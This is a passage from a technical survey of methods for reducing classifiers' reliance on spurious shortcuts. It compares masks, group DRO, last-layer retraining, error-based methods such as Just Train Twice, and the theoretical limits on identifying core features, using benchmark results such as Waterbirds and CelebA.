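Another advantage of the validation images is that half of each kind of bird is on the unusual background. Somebody had to produce those images as well as label them. Refitting the last layer on the training images, which include only 56 waterbirds on land, works less well.

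The frozen features also limit how much retraining the last layer can help. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### Last-layer retraining on skin images

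Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on the ISIC skin images, some of which contain coloured patches. No malignant image has a patch, so one of the four groups, malignant images with patches, was empty. The researchers filled it by pasting patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They had to know what the patches look like and cut them out, which requires as much knowledge of the shortcut as an annotator needs to draw a mask.

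| Group | ERM | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one where ERM did worst, so their main result is that group's rise from 64.4% to 85.8%. But after retraining, the lowest figure is 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch.

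Much of the change may have little to do with patches. On images without a patch, accuracy averaged over the two classes rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The network mostly became more likely to predict "malignant". This is expected because half the lesions in the retraining set were malignant, compared with only 12% of the original training images.

The figures for images with patches are odder. Pasting a patch onto a malignant lesion made almost no difference to the ordinary network. After retraining, accuracy was higher on images with a patch than on those without one, by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 points for benign ones. A network that ignored patches wouldn't show these gaps. The retrained network may have been able to tell pasted patches from real ones. In the retraining set, every lesion with a pasted patch was malignant and every lesion with a real one was benign. If so,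 pasting patches to fill the empty group created a new shortcut.

Le and colleagues suspected for other reasons that the patches still mattered. Retraining had set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, and the discarded features included some that responded mainly to patches. But they found that some of the remaining features responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. A last layer could cancel out a patch if one feature registered the lesion plus the patch and another registered the patch alone, but it can't recover the lesion from a feature that stops responding to it when a patch appears. The researchers caution that their findings may not extend to other datasets and that the activation maps they relied on may be inaccurate.

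### What a label requires and what a mask requires

The table compares what people have to supply for each method. It leaves out the labelled images that most researchers also use for tuning.

| Requirement | Irrelevance mask | Relevance mask | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the shortcut | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Locate something in the input | The shortcut | The core feature | No | No |
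| Annotate | Some training examples | Some training examples | Every training example | A small balanced set |
| Have examples where the shortcut fails | No | No | Yes, in the training data | Yes, in the balanced set |

Unlike a mask, a label doesn't require anyone to see the shortcut. Suppose a hospital sends most of its pneumonia patients to one X-ray machine and most other patients to another. The machines leave slightly different traces, and a network learns to tell them apart. No mask could isolate those traces. But if the hospital has recorded which machine took each X-ray, the machine and the diagnosis together define four groups that group DRO can use. Sagawa and colleagues give similar cases where people can specify the groups in advance, including batch effects in biology, which are differences between sets of samples processed separately.

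If the hospital hasn't recorded which machine took each X-ray, knowing that the two machines differ doesn't help, because nobody can sort the images by machine. Even with that record, group DRO protects only against changes in the mix of these four groups, and not against X-rays from a third machine.

Labels also suit shortcuts that occupy the same pixels as the core feature, as gender does in CelebA. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues report that they could recover the shape of coloured digits from networks that had scored 0% on the worst group. Masks achieved nothing close to that in the earlier experiment on coloured digits.

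Masks do better than group labels when the shortcut never fails in the available data. In Decoy MNIST, the shade of the grey square indicated the digit in every training image, and a mask over the square still worked. Grouping those images by shade would have produced no group in which the square indicated the wrong digit. Last-layer retraining can use examples from elsewhere in which the shortcut fails, if any exist.

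A developer can also name a shortcut without having noticed it. A cautious developer might group X-rays by machine simply because the machine was recorded, without checking whether it predicts the diagnosis. In that sense, the strong form of the claim fails for these methods too. But it's hard to take this precaution with many attributes at once. Ten yes-or-no entries from the hospital's records and two diagnoses make 2,048 groups. A dataset the size of Waterbirds would average between two and three images per group, and many groups would be empty.

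A coarser label may be enough. For CivilComments, Liu and colleagues ran group DRO with only four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any identity. They measured accuracy on 16 groups defined by eight particular identities. The lowest group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.9%. But balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well, so it isn't clear that the identity label contributed much.

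### Labelling one of two shortcuts

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested what happens when people label one shortcut and miss another. They made UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures with a car in the centre, a scene behind it and an object to its right. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Both the scene and the object are shortcuts, because urban cars usually appear in an alley or at a crosswalk with an object such as a fire hydrant or stop sign, while country cars usually appear on a forest or field road with an object such as a cow or horse.

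The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* gives 4,000 training images per class, so neither matches in 20 images across the two classes. In the test images, each shortcut matches the car half the time.

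Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls when a shortcut is wrong. The table converts those drops into accuracies.

| Training and labels | Only the background wrong | Only the object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
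| Last-layer retraining, both labelled | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, background labelled | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, object labelled | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |

Group DRO with background labels made the network much better on unusual backgrounds and much worse on unusual objects. With object labels, the reverse happened. Last-layer retraining showed the same pattern more weakly, and its smaller losses amount to only a few of the 500 test images.

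Group DRO allows this because of how the dataset is designed. With only the backgrounds labelled, there are four groups, and the object matches the car in 95% of the training images in each one. A network that used only the object would therefore score 95% in every group, which is excellent by the measure that group DRO optimises.

Labelling both shortcuts works better, but it creates eight groups, the smallest of which has ten training images. One simple method discards images until all groups are equally large, which leaves about 80 of the 8,000. Its accuracy was only 71.1% when each group was weighted by its share of the training set.

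Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a theory of when correcting one shortcut makes things worse. It concerns linear models in which each feature agrees with the label with some probability ρ and contributes evidence of

$$s=\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

for or against the right answer. The model is correct if the total is positive. Suppose that the car alone would give the right answer 90% of the time, which makes its evidence 2.20. Each shortcut is right 95% of the time, which makes 2.94. When only the object is wrong, the two shortcuts cancel, and the model is correct by 2.20. If someone now removes the background's influence, the total becomes 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, and the model is wrong. The background had been making up for the misleading object, much as the noticed shortcut did in the earlier three-feature example. When both shortcuts are wrong, the same removal improves the total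 from −3.69 to −0.74, which still isn't enough.

Alavi proves that this holds generally in the linear model. Dealing with more shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst combination, but it can lower accuracy in others. The UrbanCars results fit this, since every partly labelled method did better than ERM when both shortcuts were wrong. The theory covers edits that randomise a shortcut, not methods that use group labels, but balancing the groups similarly breaks the link between the shortcut and the class. The theory also implies that people needn't find every shortcut, because the core feature only has to outweigh the ones that remain. If one shortcut that matches the class 95% of the time remained, the car alone would have to predict the class correctly more than 95% of the time.

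Real shortcuts may combine in less orderly ways. *MiMu* (2025) tests a method for transformers on several shortcuts at once but leaves open the effect of their interactions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the usual tests confirm that a model avoids the known shortcuts, but don't show that it uses anything meaningful instead.

Li and colleagues also found an unlabelled shortcut in ImageNet, one of the most widely used image collections. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from the websites of carton factories. None of the validation images of cartons has one, so the standard test gave little sign of the problem beyond a low score for cartons (48%, compared with 76% overall). Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images reduced a standard network's overall accuracy from 76.1% to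 49.4%. Group labels could have corrected this, but ImageNet has no label for watermarks, and nobody would have thought of adding one before the discovery.

They also report that training against the texture or background shortcut increased reliance on the watermark. The evidence for this is weaker than in UrbanCars. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, but that is a difference of three out of 50 validation images.

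### When a minority group itself changes

Even with every shortcut labelled, group DRO assumes that the training examples of each group are representative of it. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, argue that this is least likely for minority groups, which matter most. For example, the 56 training images of waterbirds on land might mostly show gulls among bamboo, while later images with the same group label show pelicans in a broadleaf forest. They report that existing methods consistently fail when minority groups shift in this way, and that just dividing the same data differently into training and test images can cause such a shift.

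Their remedy lets each group vary, as well as the mixture of groups. Training minimises the loss for the worst version of the worst group, where a version may move each example by up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. They measure this distance between the features the network computes just before its last layer, because distances between raw pixels mean little. Under this formula, waterbirds on land can move about eight times as far as landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues used the same square root to add a constant to the loss of small groups, but this doesn't prepare the network for birds it hasn't seen.

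This extension needs the same group labels as before. It might still offer some protection against an unlabelled shortcut, because the makeup of each group changes when the shortcut stops holding. If people label only the backgrounds in UrbanCars, the objects match the cars in 95% of each group's images during training and in half of them at test time. The permitted distance would have to be large enough to turn a fire hydrant into a cow to cover that change. The same distance might also let a sedan look like a van while keeping the sedan's label, and the group labels don't indicate which of the two changes the network should learn to ignore.

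## Just Train Twice and other methods that find affected examples from model errors

A network that relies on the background makes most of its mistakes on birds in unusual places. Those mistakes could be used to find the images that group DRO needs people to label, and training could then correct the shortcut without anyone naming it. People would only need to provide the ordinary class labels, including those for the 240 Waterbirds images in which the bird and the background don't match.

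### Training twice

Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, has two stages:

1. Train a network with ERM for T epochs (passes through the training data), then collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set E.
2. Train a new network on all the training data, with each example in the error set repeated λ times.

The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

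If λ is 1, this is ERM. The first stage has to stop early because a network that trains for long enough memorises the exceptions too, which leaves the error set empty.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). They made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. Liu and colleagues also report how much more often each group appears in the error set than in the training data, which is enough to estimate the error set's makeup.

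| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that these images are included because waterbirds are rare in the training data, whatever their background. Most of the landbirds on water are missing from the error set, although ordinary networks do almost as badly on them as on waterbirds on land.

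Keeping the waterbirds on water in the error set helps. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. A calculation with λ = 50, chosen only for illustration, suggests why. Repeating the whole error set raises the share of waterbirds that are on land from 5% to 24%. If the waterbirds on water are not repeated, 70% of waterbirds are on land, compared with 51% of landbirds, so land becomes a sign of a waterbird, which partly reverses the shortcut.

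The next table gives worst-group accuracy on all four datasets and the share of the gap between ERM and group DRO that Just Train Twice closed.

| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

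The average is 75%. The CivilComments result is the weakest evidence for using errors, since balancing the classes did about as well there. The method also lowers average accuracy, which fell from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

Keeping the error set fixed seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues updated it every 20 epochs during the second stage, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 72.1%. They also tried CVaR DRO, an older method that focuses at every step on the examples with the highest current loss. It reached 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. On CelebA it emphasised only 13% of the blond men, while the fixed error set contained almost 95% of them. Liu and colleagues leave the reason open. Presumably, once the network starts to get the exceptions right, training stops emphasising them and the network returns to the shortcut.

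### Difficult and mislabelled images

The error set doesn't record why the network got an image wrong. A photograph of a gull may be in the set because the gull is standing in a forest, because the photograph is poor, or because somebody mislabelled it.

Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy was 86.0% instead of 86.7%. The particular images therefore mattered little, as long as the mix of groups stayed the same. Examples that are merely difficult do harm when they crowd out the minority groups. This may have happened on MultiNLI, where the worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data.

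Mislabelled images are a more serious problem. Suppose annotators had swapped the labels on 2% of the Waterbirds training images. About 70 landbirds on land would then be labelled "waterbird", outnumbering the genuine waterbirds on land. A network that relies on the background would classify nearly all of these 70 images as landbirds, which would count as errors. The second stage would then repeat the images, teaching the new network that they show waterbirds. Group labels would not prevent this, since group DRO would also count a mislabelled landbird on land as a waterbird on land.

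The similarity between exceptions and labelling mistakes extends beyond this example. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, note that minority examples look mislabelled to a network used to predict the shortcut. Someone cleaning a dataset might therefore throw them away. Learning from Failure, a method from 2020, finds these examples with a loss that researchers had designed to tolerate wrong labels. The loss gives more weight to examples the first network already gets right, so that network ignores the exceptions. A second network then trains with more weight on them.

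### How tuning brings the labels back

Liu and colleagues chose T, λ and the weight decay by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. They also tested choosing them by average accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
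|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |

When tuned without group labels, Just Train Twice did worse than an ordinary network tuned with them. Tuning for average accuracy tends to favour weak weight decay and long training, which both make it easier for a network to memorise exceptions. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse when it trained for fewer or more.

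Tuning requires few labels. Liu and colleagues still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when they tuned with only 119 validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 were enough. The main obstacle is that a person has to know the background matters before labeling even one image by it, and Liu and colleagues concede that this awareness may be hard to achieve in real applications.

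A method can also depend on group labels through settings taken from earlier work. Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, point out that two earlier methods for inferring groups used settings copied from the group DRO experiments. Sagawa and colleagues had found those settings using true group labels, so both methods benefited from labels that they did not appear to use.

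Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, reduced the computation this approach needs. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) retrains only the last layer of the original network, rather than training a second one, and uses examples held back from the first round. An example gets more weight if the original network gave its correct class a low probability. A constant γ controls how much more, and if γ is 0 the method only balances the classes. AFR doesn't require stopping the first network early, but Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, point out that it still needs validation images with group labels to choose its settings.

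### Inferring groups for tuning as well

To remove this dependence, a method has to infer groups in the validation data as well as the training data. Roburin and colleagues cluster images by visual style, which they measure by which of a network's features tend to occur together in an image, regardless of position. This measure captures textures and colours more than shapes. Each combination of a cluster and a class serves as a group, both for group DRO and for tuning. The method suits shortcuts in the background, but a small tag in the corner of an X-ray would probably not change the style enough for the tagged images to form their own cluster.

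Tsirigotis and colleagues' method, uLA, starts with a network trained on images without class labels, mostly by learning to recognise altered copies of the same picture. (For Waterbirds, they used a network already trained on ImageNet.) They keep the network's features fixed and train a linear classifier on them to predict the class. A linear classifier has little capacity to memorise exceptions, so its predictions should follow the shortcut and can be used in place of the missing shortcut labels.

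The main network then trains with an adjustment to its outputs:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto\exp\!\big(h_\theta(x)_y+\eta\log\hat p(y\mid\hat y_{\text{simple}})\big)$$

Here $h_\theta(x)_y$ is the network's own score for class y, $\hat y_{\text{simple}}$ is the simple classifier's prediction, and $\hat p$ is how often class y occurs in the training data when the simple classifier makes that prediction. Suppose that 95% of the images the simple classifier classifies as waterbirds are waterbirds. With η = 1, "waterbird" starts with an advantage of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 on those images. The network gains little by learning the background, because the adjustment already supplies that information. To classify the other 5% correctly, the network has to find enough evidence in the bird to overcome the advantage. On new images, Tsirigotis and colleagues use only the network's own scores.

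For tuning, they group the validation images by true class and by the simple classifier's prediction. On Waterbirds and CelebA this makes four groups, and they choose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy, without using true group labels. On their other datasets they use the average accuracy across groups instead, because they found worst-group accuracy more suitable when there are few classes. They presumably learned this from benchmark results, which require group labels.

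Tsirigotis and colleagues also trained networks to name the shape of a coloured object held by a robotic arm in a photograph. Some combinations of shape and colour never occurred in training, so an error set couldn't include them. When each shape appeared in half of the colours during training, accuracy over all combinations was 47.7% for ERM, 48.9% for Just Train Twice, 46.0% for group DRO and 80.5% for uLA. Based on their own tests, they attribute uLA's advantage here to its training without class labels, not to the inferred groups.

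Ghaznavi and colleagues use losses. Their method, EVaLS, takes the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss from each class, and retrains the last layer on them. High-loss examples come more often from minority groups and low-loss ones from majority groups, so the right k can give a balanced set. For this to work, there must be some range of outputs where minority examples outnumber majority ones. If the outputs form a bell curve in each group, and the majority's curve is the wider one, this requires

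$$\frac{(\mu_{\text{maj}}-\mu_{\text{min}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{maj}}^2-\sigma_{\text{min}}^2)}+\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{maj}}}{\sigma_{\text{min}}}\;\ge\;\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in each group, and ε is the minority's share of the class. With a share of 5% and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the means must be at least 3.7 apart. A shortcut that only slightly affects the network's outputs would fail this condition.

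Ghaznavi and colleagues choose k without group labels by splitting each class of the validation data into two parts. An existing algorithm makes the split, using the network's predictions to make the parts differ as much as possible in how features relate to the label. They keep the k that gives the highest accuracy on the worst part. On datasets with shortcuts, the minority group's share differed between the two parts by 28.7 percentage points on average. The difference was only one or two points for two of the three classes in MultiNLI, and 0.8 points for the rarer class in CivilComments, so they don't apply the full method to either dataset.

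### Partial labels against none

Ghaznavi and colleagues also compared their method with supervision from people who know about one shortcut but miss another. They placed a photograph, which determines the class, above a red or green picture of a digit or a piece of clothing. Whether the lower picture showed a digit or clothing was one shortcut and its colour was another, but the group labels recorded only the first.

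When colour matched the class in 95% of the images, last-layer retraining with these incomplete labels scored about 35 points lower than with labels for both shortcuts. EVaLS did better than retraining with the incomplete labels, and it did better with no group labels than when it used the incomplete ones for tuning. This fits the UrbanCars experiments, in which labelling one shortcut often increased reliance on the other. Labels direct the correction towards the shortcuts somebody noticed, while errors and losses at least reflect everything the network relies on.

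### Newer signals from features and blurred images

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) averages the network's features for each class, then checks whether each example's features are closer to its own class's average or to another's. If the shortcut is strong, a waterbird on land will be closer to the landbird average.

In their mathematical model, the core feature has strength 1, the shortcut has strength B and agrees with the label with probability ρ. The exceptions end up on the wrong side exactly when

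$$B^2(2\rho-1)>1$$

B must exceed 1.05 for a shortcut that agrees with the label 95% of the time, and 1.41 for one that agrees 75% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for weaker shortcuts.

They then average the typical and exceptional examples of each class with equal weight, which should cancel the shortcut. Next, they learn to rescale the features so that every example moves towards the average for its class, which shrinks the features that carry the shortcut. They then train a new classifier on the rescaled features. They evaluate the network after the last epoch, so they don't need group labels to decide when to stop.

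*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids early stopping in a different way. After a network has memorised its training images, its losses on them no longer separate the groups. Kumar proposes that the network classifies typical images by a shared rule but fits the exceptions one by one, so its answers on the exceptions are more fragile. Blurring every Waterbirds training image changed the network's answer for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

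This test flagged 462 images, of which 169 (36.6%) belonged to a minority group. Kumar then retrained the network, sampling flagged and unflagged images of each class equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used true group labels. With equal sampling, about 26% of the waterbirds drawn were on land and 18% of the landbirds drawn were on water. This difference may be why accuracy improved more for waterbirds on land (by 23.5 points) than for landbirds on water (by 3.2 points).

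Kumar used group labels only to evaluate the method, but tested it on one dataset with one random seed and never varied the size of the blur. The blur was about a tenth of the image wide, so it removed fine detail but left coarse structure and colour. It may therefore hide the bird but leave the water, making the network rely on the background, which is a simpler explanation than memorisation. The same blur might remove a shortcut made of fine detail, such as small lettering or a machine's texture. The network could then change its answer on typical images, and the method would emphasise the wrong ones.

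*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates new images of rare cases instead of repeating old ones. It clusters the images in each class using features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. On Waterbirds, 93.7% of images had the most common background in their cluster, so the clusters largely separate land from water. An image generator learns a new word for each cluster and produces extra training images for the rare clusters, plus a balanced set for retraining the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 77.5% with the extra training images alone and to 89.5% when the last layer was also retrained, so the retraining probably contributed most of the gain.

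CLIP brings in human judgement from outside the dataset, since people who caption a photograph often mention the surroundings. The developer also has to choose settings. Luo and colleagues merge clusters that are too similar, with a threshold multiplier of 2.5 on Waterbirds and 4.0 on CelebA, and do not explain how they chose these values. When they retrained the last layer of an ordinary Waterbirds network with 8, 12 or 16 generated images per merged cluster, worst-group accuracy was 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9%, respectively. A developer without group labels couldn't tell which number of images worked best.

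| Method | Signal in place of the group label | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Errors of a briefly trained network | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| AFR | Low probability for the correct class | Yes | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| uLA | Predictions of a simple classifier | No | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| EVaLS | Highest and lowest losses | No | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Distance from class averages | None reported | 91.1% | 84.3% |
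| Kumar | Answers that change under blur | None reported | 80.8% | Not tested |
| SAGE | Clusters of similar images | None reported | 89.5% | 85.7% |

Small differences between these figures mean little, because the methods start from networks of different quality. The papers' comparison tables also need checking. Just Train Twice and AFR use group labels for validation and uLA does not, but the table in *Let Samples Speak* lists the reverse.

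### Testing for unknown shortcuts with known ones

The Waterbirds validation set helps some methods in a way the table does not show. Half of each kind of bird in the set appears on the unusual background. EVaLS retrains the last layer on part of this set, and Li and colleagues learn their rescaling from it. Neither method reads the group labels, but both learn from images in which the background does not predict the bird. Sagawa and colleagues could build such a set only because they already knew about the shortcut. A hospital that collects its validation and training images in the same way would not have a set balanced like this.

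CelebA is a fairer test, because men make up about 6% of the blond people in both the training and validation sets. EVaLS and the method of Li and colleagues still reached about 85% there, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. SAGE doesn't use the validation images, so its Waterbirds result doesn't benefit from their balance. These results are good evidence that training can weaken a shortcut without anyone labelling it, at least when the shortcut is strong and the data include exceptions.

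It is less certain how well this carries over to unknown shortcuts. Every worst-group accuracy in the table is based on groups that someone had already defined. Researchers also see benchmark scores while developing a method, and are unlikely to publish one that fails on Waterbirds. The benchmark's group labels can therefore influence which methods get published, even if no method uses them. Tsirigotis and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks differ from real situations, where the shortcuts are unknown.

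Li and colleagues come closer to such a situation with CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays for which they specify no shortcut. Their method raised worst-group accuracy to 70.2%, from 31.2% with ERM, compared with 60.4% for Just Train Twice and 74.5% for group DRO. But the groups still came from an existing benchmark, so a shortcut that cuts across them could have gone unmeasured.

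To show that their method had found the right shortcuts, Li and colleagues also compared heat maps. The network's attention moved from the background to the bird on Waterbirds, and from medical devices to clinically relevant areas on CheXpert. On CelebA it moved from the hair to the face, which they also count as an improvement. But the usual CelebA task is to recognise hair colour, so the network's attention should be on the hair. The heat maps may come from another of their experiments, which used the same photographs but swapped the two attributes, so that the network had to predict gender and hair colour was the shortcut. Moving from hair to face is an improvement only in that version of the task.

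## Why training data alone cannot say which feature is the shortcut

The two CelebA tasks use the same photographs with different labels, so a network can at least learn from the labels whether to predict hair colour or gender. But two situations can have the same inputs and labels and still differ in which feature is the shortcut. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can always find the core features from inputs and labels alone, so a method also needs extra information or an assumption about the data.

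### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that a network has to distinguish poisonous mushrooms from edible ones by their spots and their colour. Spots match the label if a mushroom is spotted and poisonous or plain and edible. Colour matches if it is red and poisonous or brown and edible. Half of the mushrooms are poisonous, and the training data have these proportions in both classes:

| Spots match the label | Colour matches the label | Share of mushrooms |
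|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 64% |
| Yes | No | 16% |
| No | Yes | 16% |
| No | No | 4% |

Half of the mushrooms come from one forest and half from another, but nobody recorded which forest each one came from. Two different situations could have produced these data.

| | Spots match, forest 1 | Spots match, forest 2 | Colour matches, forest 1 | Colour matches, forest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots are the core feature | 80% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
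| Colour is the core feature | 90% | 70% | 80% | 80% |

Within each forest, the two features match or fail independently. If spots are the core feature, both features match for 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the mushrooms in forest 1 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% in forest 2, which averages 64%. Swapping the features leaves all four averages unchanged. (The probabilities are those that Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) used in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, which is about networks that classify graphs such as molecules.)

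An algorithm that receives the mixed data therefore returns the same model in both worlds. Suppose people use this model in a third forest, where the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time. A model that relies only on spots scores 80% if spots are the core feature and 10% if colour is. A model that uses both features and guesses when they disagree scores 45% either way. No model can score above 55% in both worlds, and a model can reach 55% in both only by contradicting the two features whenever they agree. More mushrooms from the same two forests wouldn't help, because the proportions would still be the same in both worlds.

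The symmetry makes the example simple, but the result doesn't depend on it. In Lin and colleagues' own version, one feature matches the label 75% of the time and the other 85%, and either could be the core feature. Their theorem covers data mixed from several environments, meaning sets of conditions such as the two forests, where the shortcuts have some connection with the label. For any such data, there is another process that would produce exactly the same distribution but in which at least one of the shortcuts is a core feature. (They define core features as direct causes of the label.)

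One experiment tested this with two datasets of red and green handwritten digits. In both, the training label matches the digit's shape 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time. Shape is the core feature in one dataset and colour in the other. The shortcut matches the label in only 10% of the new images.

| Method | Shape is core: training images | Shape is core: new images | Colour is core: training images | Colour is core: new images |
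|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with known environments | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every environment. EIIL does the same after inferring the environments from an ordinary network's predictions. Without known environments, each method has almost the same training accuracy on both datasets, as expected if it learns the same rule from both, but does badly on one of them.

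### Extra information that separates the worlds

Someone who knows which forest each mushroom came from can solve the puzzle by counting, because only the core feature matches equally often in both. Lin and colleagues generalise this to any auxiliary information Z, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method uses Z to divide the data into environments, and they prove that it finds the core features under two conditions (plus some technical assumptions). In the formulas, H is the uncertainty that remains about the label Y, and π(Z) is a way of dividing the data:

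$$H(Y\mid X_{\text{core}},\pi(Z))=H(Y\mid X_{\text{core}})\quad\text{for every }\pi$$

$$H(Y\mid X_{\text{shortcut}})-H(Y\mid X_{\text{shortcut}},\pi(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some }\pi$$

Once the core features are known, Z must add no information about the label. For every shortcut, there must also be some division of the data across which its relation to the label changes. Lin and colleagues prove that their method can fail if either condition is not met. If spots are the core feature, knowing the forest leaves the uncertainty about the label given spots at 0.722 bits but lowers the uncertainty given colour from 0.722 to 0.675 bits. Both conditions then hold, and the method can identify colour as the shortcut.

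A record that predicts the label too directly breaks the condition on core features. In one experiment, networks learned to classify land cover from satellite data and were then tested on sites in Africa, which was absent from the training data. Accuracy was 58.3% for empirical risk minimisation (ERM), 66.1% when the method used location as Z, and 62.5% when it used climate. Climate breaks the condition because it carries information about vegetation beyond what the core features provide.

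People can supply useful auxiliary information without naming the shortcut. Lin and colleagues trained networks to recognise smiles in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut, and withheld the gender labels from their method. The worst test accuracy rose from 47.6% for ERM to 67.3% when the method used seven other attributes, including youth, eyeglasses and blond hair, but it didn't rise when the method used only one. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, although the researchers knew about the shortcut when they picked the attributes. Chen and colleagues object that such information is often unavailable, and that nobody can verify the conditions without further assumptions.

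An error set can't replace this information, because it comes from the same inputs and labels. Suppose the first network classifies by colour. Colour then matches the label for every mushroom the network classifies correctly and for none that it gets wrong, while spots match for 80% of both groups, so spots look like the stable feature. If the network had used spots, colour would have looked stable instead. Splitting the data by errors always favours the feature that the first network didn't use, so it helps only if that network used the shortcut.

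### What each approach adds

Every method in the earlier sections therefore brings in something besides inputs and labels.

| Approach | What it adds | When this is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance mask | A judgement that some evidence is wrong | Nobody marked the shortcut |
| Relevance mask | A judgement about where the right evidence is | The shortcut is in the same place |
| Group labels | A choice of which feature to balance | Nobody named the shortcut, or it never fails in the data |
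| Auxiliary records | Information about changing conditions | The record predicts the label directly, or the shortcut doesn't vary with it |
| Errors and losses | The assumptions that networks learn the shortcut first and that the data contain exceptions | The network learns the core feature first or both together, or there are no exceptions |

In the mushroom example, group labels add no data, because colour is already one of the inputs. If someone groups the mushrooms by label and colour, spots match the label for 80% of the mushrooms in every group, and group DRO will favour spots. Grouping them by label and spots would make it favour colour. The people who define the groups therefore decide which feature the model shouldn't depend on.

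### A proof that the simpler feature comes first

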